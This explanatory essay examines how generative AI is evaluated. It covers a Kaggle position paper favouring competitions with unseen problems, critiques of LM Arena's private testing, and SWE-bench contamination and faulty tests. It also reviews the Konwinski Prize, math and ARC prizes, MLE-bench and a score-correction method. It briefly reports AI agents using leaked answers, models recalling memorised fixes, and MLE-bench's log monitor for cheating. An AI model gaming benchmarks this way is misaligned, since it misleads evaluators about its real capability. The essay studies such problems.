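Sculley and colleagues want researchers to treat competition results as the gold standard of evidence about generative AI, and to use them much more. In particular, they recommend meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. Sculley had complained in 2022 that machine learning had hardly any. Meta-analyses would also help with the problem that each competition describes a single moment, since a method that does well in twenty unrelated competitions probably does so for reasons that will last.

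They also ask model providers to promise not to collect test data. If evaluators could rely on this promise, they could test the strongest models on secret questions and reuse those questions later. But unlike the offline competition, this would require trusting companies that have something to gain by breaking the promise, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether they had kept it.

### The objections they consider

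Some researchers think static benchmarks are good enough. They cost little to run, anyone can use them, and a model that improves on dozens of them has probably improved. The paper responds that test answers can leak into training data, so a rising score alone doesn't show whether a model reasons better or has memorised the answers. Leakage is a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but a less convincing reason to ignore very large ones, especially when a model improves on tests written after its training ended.

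Another objection is that a deadline excludes good work, since a team with a better idea may need another month. On the paper's premises this exclusion is justified, because anyone who starts later may have learned from the published solutions. Sculley and colleagues also maintain that combining different teams' submissions adds little. If so, the teams may have found nearly everything there was to find, and a latecomer would be unlikely to do much better.

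They published no data to support that claim, though Kaggle has the submissions needed to test it. Even if the claim is true, the reason could be that contestants share code and ideas throughout a contest. Combining models helps when they make different mistakes, so if most contestants end up with versions of the same approach, combining their work will add little even when a much better approach exists.

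Others say that the only test that counts is how a model performs in real use. Sculley's papers on technical debt partly support this objection, since they describe how models that pass their tests go wrong in products. However, each company sees only its own users. It can find out whether a new model works better than its old one, but nobody else can check the result or compare it with a competitor's. A company that relies on real use also finds a dangerous fault only after it has affected someone.

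### LM Arena

The remaining objection is that Chatbot Arena, by then also known as LM Arena, already gives the field what it needs. Its visitors write new questions every day, so there is no fixed test to memorise. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, released days before the position paper, is the most detailed study of why this may not be enough.

Singh and colleagues combined records of two million votes covering 243 models. They found that some companies could test many versions of a model on the site under false names and publish only one. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

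Picking the best of many scores is the "winner's curse" again. If a company submits $N$ equally good versions, and chance moves each measured rating up or down with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best rating will on average be too high by

$$c_N\,\sigma, \qquad c_2 \approx 0.56,\quad c_{27} \approx 2.0$$

Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a Cohere model. One was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, which implies a $\sigma$ of about 10. At that level of noise, the best of 27 identical copies would be rated about 20 points too high. On the usual Elo scale, a 20-point lead means winning 53% of the votes instead of 50%.

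LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, that any company could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. It also objected to a simulation in which private testing added as much as 100 points, because the result depended on a spread the researchers had chosen. It estimated that 50 private tests add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes come in.

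They are right that luck fades, but a company's versions usually differ, and then choosing the top scorer has a lasting effect. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, which had done about equally well on the company's own tests, scored 1097 and 1059. A company that can try both will publish the one Arena voters prefer, which may be no better at anything else. LMArena replied that helping companies find their best model "is a good thing". The programmer Simon Willison, writing about the site's first public reply, was disappointed that it skipped over this point. He thought the policy encourages companies to game the ranking and hides how their other versions did.

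Companies whose models appear more often also collect more of the visitors' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received less than a third. To measure the data's effect, they trained three copies of a small model on different proportions of Arena data and compared them with one of Meta's models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site. The copy trained on no Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, and the one trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The two scored about the same on MMLU, a general test of knowledge (66.5% and 65.9%). LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a static test judged by a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain on the site itself. That is fair, though some gain there seems likely.

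*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* distinguishes training on the test set from training on the test task. Only the first is clearly cheating. A company that trains its model on thousands of old Arena questions is training on the test task, and it still benefits when the questions are new each day. Kaggle's competitors train on the test task too, but they all get the same training data. They also have to choose their final entries before they see the private scores, so they can't publish the luckiest of 27 results.

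### Whether the conclusion follows

A sound evaluation has to avoid leakage, which can make a test worthless, but avoiding leakage isn't enough. A secret test can still have wrong answers in its solution file or measure the wrong thing. Johnson and colleagues noted that the earthquake competition weighted errors at every moment equally, although accuracy matters most just before a quake.

Secrecy can also make a test less precise, because new problems are expensive to write and there may be few of them. With 50 questions, the score of a model that gets about half of them right has a standard error of seven percentage points, which is more than the gap between many rival models. A static benchmark with 10,000 questions gives a more precise score, but that score can be more misleading than the small test's if the benchmark has leaked badly enough.

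Competitions are also subject to the winner's curse. If 1,000 equally good teams each expect to get 80% of 10,000 private examples right, and their mistakes are independent, the winner will typically score about 81.3%. Shared methods make the real effect smaller, but a winning score is still likely to overstate the winner's accuracy a little. The position of a whole group of methods on the leaderboard is better evidence than which team came first.

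All eleven authors did this work at Kaggle, and they concluded that the field should value Kaggle's main product more highly. Kaggle's owner, Google, also sells generative models. Their evidence about leaks deserves more trust than this might suggest, because it consists of embarrassing mistakes in their own competitions. They were also on friendly terms with LM Arena, and *Chatbot Arena* (2024) lists Kaggle among the project's sponsors. However, the claim that combining submissions adds little and the secrecy of the test data both favour their employer, and readers have to take both on trust. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on organisations that hide part of how they test language models, and the position paper's proposal would make the whole field rely on whoever keeps the solution file.

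## What competitions with unseen problems have found

### The Konwinski Prize

In December 2024 Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, announced a contest that came close to directly testing the paper's argument. He worked with Kaggle on a version of SWE-bench, a popular test of AI coding, in which the problems did not exist when the teams submitted their programs.

SWE-bench uses real bug reports and feature requests, called issues, from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A model gets the text of an issue and the project's code from before developers resolved it, and has to write a change that resolves it. The model passes if its change satisfies tests written by the project's developers. The issues and the developers' fixes are public, and AI companies train their models on much of GitHub, so a model may have already seen the fixes. Konwinski (2024) wanted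 to know how the leaderboard would look if nobody could have seen the test in advance.

Konwinski offered a million dollars for the first entry to solve 90% of the new issues. Entries had to use open-weight models and ran offline on Kaggle's hardware. The organisers started collecting the test issues only after the March 2025 deadline, by which time 616 teams had entered (Konwinski, 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). The winner, announced in July, solved 7.5% of them. That month the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that engineers had checked, was about 75%. It had been 55% when the prize was announced, according to Semafor.

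The gap between 75% and 7.5% can't be attributed to contamination alone, because much else differed. The best SWE-bench scores came from closed models running on their developers' computers, and some of these models were released after the prize's March deadline. Kaggle's scoring rule also took points off for wrong fixes, so teams had a reason to skip issues they might have solved. Engineers had also removed many unclear problems from SWE-bench Verified. On the full SWE-bench, which still contained them, the top score was only about 34%. A cleaner comparison would run the winning program on old and new issues with the same hardware and scoring.

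A later study, *BenchChecker* (2026), gives a rough idea of how much contamination matters. When researchers removed the problems they judged contaminated from SWE-bench Verified, the top ten scores fell by up to 11.8%. A fall of that size would take a score of 75% to about 66%, still far above 7.5%. All ten entries lost more than 20% of their score on issues that would take an engineer one to four hours, but less than 10% on issues that would take under an hour. This difference makes sense, because a model that remembers the fix to an easy bug could probably have found it anyway. On Multi-SWE-bench, a related test whose problems are generally harder for the models, the top scores fell by up to 55.9%.

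Issues collected after the deadline can still contain their own solutions. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier manual check of SWE-bench, which found that in about a third of the successful fixes, the solution was already in the issue's text or comments.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. It explained the decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). One reason, which Konwinski had suspected, was that models remembered some of the problems or their fixes. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem to see what they remembered. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their fixes. Given only a problem's identification code, Gemini produced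 details of the task description and the fix word for word, including line numbers.

The other reason was that some of the problems were faulty. OpenAI asked engineers to examine 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for changes that weren't described in the issue. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, because OpenAI only chose problems that o3 had trouble with. Still, 82 problems is about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 are out of reach, a perfect programmer who had never seen them would score about 84%, compared with the best score at the time of 80.9%.

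Faulty tests also increase the advantage a model gains from contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting named `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the project's later history. A better programmer who had not seen that history would probably have failed. Konwinski's contest used the same kind of tests, so some of the fixes that failed there may have been correct.

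OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and an audit by AI agents and engineers suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If so, only 70% are sound, and a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. With others, a model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

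OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new problems for testing models, and has said it will invest in privately written benchmarks. This is close to what Sculley and colleagues recommend, except that a company could hold the answers to tests of its own models.

### The AI Mathematical Olympiad prizes

The trading firm XTX Markets funds the AI Mathematical Olympiad, which avoids faulty tests by asking questions whose answer is a single whole number. In the first two rounds the answers ran from 0 to 999, so a guess was unlikely to be right. The organisers commissioned new problems for each round. Teams submitted programs built on open-weight models, and Kaggle ran the programs offline with limits on time and hardware.

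In 2024 the team Numina won the first progress prize by solving 29 of the 50 problems behind the private leaderboard. A team from Nvidia won the second in 2025 with 34 out of 50. The rise from 58% to 68% understates the progress, because the organisers made the second set harder. A drawback of using new problems each time is that two rounds can't be compared directly unless somebody runs the old programs on the new problems.

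Fifty problems also leave a lot to chance. If a program solves 68% of problems of this kind, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.68\times 0.32}{50}}\approx 0.066$$

or 6.6 percentage points. The usual 95% range is about two standard errors either way, so a score of 34 out of 50 is compatible with a true solving rate anywhere from 55% to 81%. A rival with 31 correct answers may well be just as good. The comparison between two teams is a little more reliable than this suggests because they face the same problems, and a hard set lowers both scores. But halving the standard error would take 200 problems.

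Differences between open and closed models can be too large for chance to explain. After the second round, the organisers and OpenAI tested an early version of o3 on the 50 problems behind the public leaderboard. With a large amount of computing power, it solved 47, or 94%. Its score was 26 percentage points higher than that of Nvidia's team on the private set, a gap of more than three standard errors. Because Kaggle's contestants had only five hours on four modest graphics chips, the result doesn't show how much of the lead came from a better model and how much from better hardware.

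### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize uses puzzles that depend as little as possible on knowledge. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so the test closely matches the position paper's idea of novelty-based generalization.

In the 2024 ARC Prize competition on Kaggle, 1,430 teams raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%. The top prize went to a team that scored 53.5%, because the team with the highest score chose not to publish its code. ARC Prize also ran a leaderboard where people could use closed models over the internet, with about 1,000 times the computing budget. Progress there was about the same, which surprised the organisers. Excluding closed models from the competition seemed to have made little difference to progress until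 OpenAI announced two weeks later that o3 had scored 75.7%.

The 2025 competition used harder puzzles. ARC Prize reports that the winning team, NVARC, scored 24.0% at 20 cents per puzzle and that the grand prize went unclaimed. In separate tests, Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, scored 37.6% at about $2.20 per puzzle. It was clearly better at the puzzles but cost about eleven times as much, and the Kaggle teams were working under a limit that made them find cheaper methods.

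For 2026 the organisers replaced the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first mid-competition award to Tufa Labs, whose entry uses a small open-weight model that writes and runs Python code to explore each game. Winners of these prizes must publish their programs, so other people can build on their methods even if no entry reaches the competition's goal that year.

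The results from both competitions show the main limit of Sculley and colleagues' proposal, which is that the models people most want to compare can't enter an offline competition. The most secure scores therefore belong to weaker models. ARC Prize tests the stronger models on a different set of hidden puzzles, but under the position paper's rule, puzzles sent "over the wire" count as leaked. The same applies to the questions in Kaggle Benchmarks.

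### From a winning score to a useful model

OpenVaccine, a 2020 Kaggle competition, shows how well winning models can work outside the contest. The messenger RNA in vaccines breaks down easily, which is why some COVID-19 vaccines needed very cold storage. Teams had to predict how quickly each part of an RNA molecule would degrade, and in four weeks they improved the predictions by about 25%. The researchers who organised the competition then tested the winning models on messenger RNAs several times longer than any the teams had worked with, and the models still beat earlier methods. Showing this took a further experiment because all the molecules used for the private leaderboard were short.

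Other competitions give less reason for confidence. In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Gaël Varoquaux and Veronika Cheplygina (2022) estimated the evaluation noise in eight Kaggle competitions on medical images by measuring how much entries' scores changed between the public and private test sets. The winner's lead over the entry at the edge of the top 10% was larger than this noise in only two of the eight. In the other six, a hospital might have gained nothing by choosing the winner over an entry ranked far below it.

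These findings are compatible. OpenVaccine compared the best new models with older methods and found a large improvement. Varoquaux and Cheplygina compared the best entries with each other, after hundreds of teams had found most of the available gains.

In coding competitions, an entry can pass its tests and still need work. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents (models that work through a task by taking actions on a computer), gave early-2025 agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents often wrote code that worked correctly but that nobody could use as it was, because it lacked tests, ignored the project's formatting or was poorly written. Konwinski's contest also judged code by automatic tests, so even a score of 90% would not have meant that a project's maintainers would accept 90% of the fixes.

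Orr and Kang (2024) make a more basic criticism in *AI as a Sport*, starting with a Kaggle contest in which more than 2,500 teams tried to tell students' essays from ones written by language models. The contest's data determine what counts as success, much as the lines on a basketball court determine what counts as a three-pointer. A team can win even if nobody has asked whether the data resemble the essays teachers receive. Once many researchers have used the same data set, they tend to forget the arbitrary choices that went into it.

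The history of shared test sets begins in the 1960s at Bell Labs, where Wilbur Highleyman and a colleague collected handwritten letters and digits from 50 people and put them on punch cards. Other laboratories asked for copies, and the collection became a common test. Highleyman called it incomplete and temporary, and said a proper standard should be better thought out. It caught on because it let researchers check reported results on the same data. Two other researchers had reported that their method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters, but on Highleyman's data it recognised only 19.6%.

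That example is also a good argument for competitions, because before researchers shared data, nobody outside a laboratory could check its claims. Much of what Orr and Kang object to comes from using one data set for years, which a competition with new problems avoids. But new problems don't help if the task was badly chosen, and a large prize can draw thousands of teams to it.

### Old competitions as a test of AI agents

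OpenAI's researchers built *MLE-bench* from 75 past Kaggle competitions, including OpenVaccine. An agent gets a competition's description and data, has up to 24 hours to train models, and wins a medal if its score would have earned one on the original private leaderboard. The best agent in October 2024 won medals in 16.9% of the competitions.

Reusing old competitions gives up most of the protection that unseen problems provide. Kaggle often keeps the test answers private even after a contest ends, so *MLE-bench* usually made a new test set from the public training data. Anyone, including a company collecting training text, could already have downloaded those answers, and many winning solutions are online too. *MLE-bench* therefore forbids agents to write predictions from memory or look up solutions. A language model checks their logs for signs of cheating, and a plagiarism detector compares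 their code with 50 public notebooks from each competition. *MLE-bench* also tested whether agents did better on competitions more familiar to the underlying model, and found no systematic effect. That result is for 2024 models and may not hold for later ones.

More ordinary leaks turned up later. In one contest, agents predict which people asking strangers online for a free pizza will get one, but the data include the giver's name, which exists only if someone gave a pizza. The *MLE-bench* leaderboard's list of known problems includes four tasks whose files reveal some or all of the answers. In spring 2026, the top agent had medals in 77.8% of the competitions but was marked as having used leaked answers. The best unmarked agent had medals in 61.3%. Four tasks out of 75 can account for at most 5.3 points of that difference, so either the top agent was better or there are unlisted leaks.

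By August, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Praxist* that their own system won medals in 80.0% of the competitions. It runs many agents in parallel and passes on what they learn. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, won medals in 73.3% with Claude Opus 4.8. Praxist's lead is only five medals, but the difference in cost is more convincing, since Praxist cost $3,054 and Claude Code cost $38,370.

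The known leaks are far too small to explain the rise from 16.9% to 80.0% in under two years. Agents might still win fewer medals in live competitions, because the medal thresholds come from people who worked with older tools, in some contests more than ten years ago. Agents have also done much worse on specialised work. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, 2026) tested several agents running on GPT-5 and other models on medical-imaging challenges, and most of their entries ranked in the 0th percentile against human experts. At least one of those agent designs, ML-Master, had won a good share of medals on MLE-bench.

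### Correcting scores instead of replacing tests

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to make better use of old problems instead of writing new ones. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, they propose a statistical correction for the inflated scores that result when a developer tries many prompts or programs on the same benchmark and reports the best score. Their method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of the candidates that the search has produced, then repeatedly splits the benchmark's questions at random into two parts. It uses one part to choose among the candidates and the other to score the choice, so luck in the first part doesn't raise the score in the second. Averaging over the splits gives an estimate, with a margin of error, of how well the whole process of tuning and choosing would do on new questions.

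Zhang and colleagues tried this on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and found that the winner's own score can overstate its performance and can change which system a developer would choose. SIREN also lets researchers compare two methods at the same tuning budget, which answers one of the main complaints in "Winner's Curse?". It can't correct for contamination, because a model that saw the whole benchmark in training has seen both the questions used to choose the winner and the questions used to score it.
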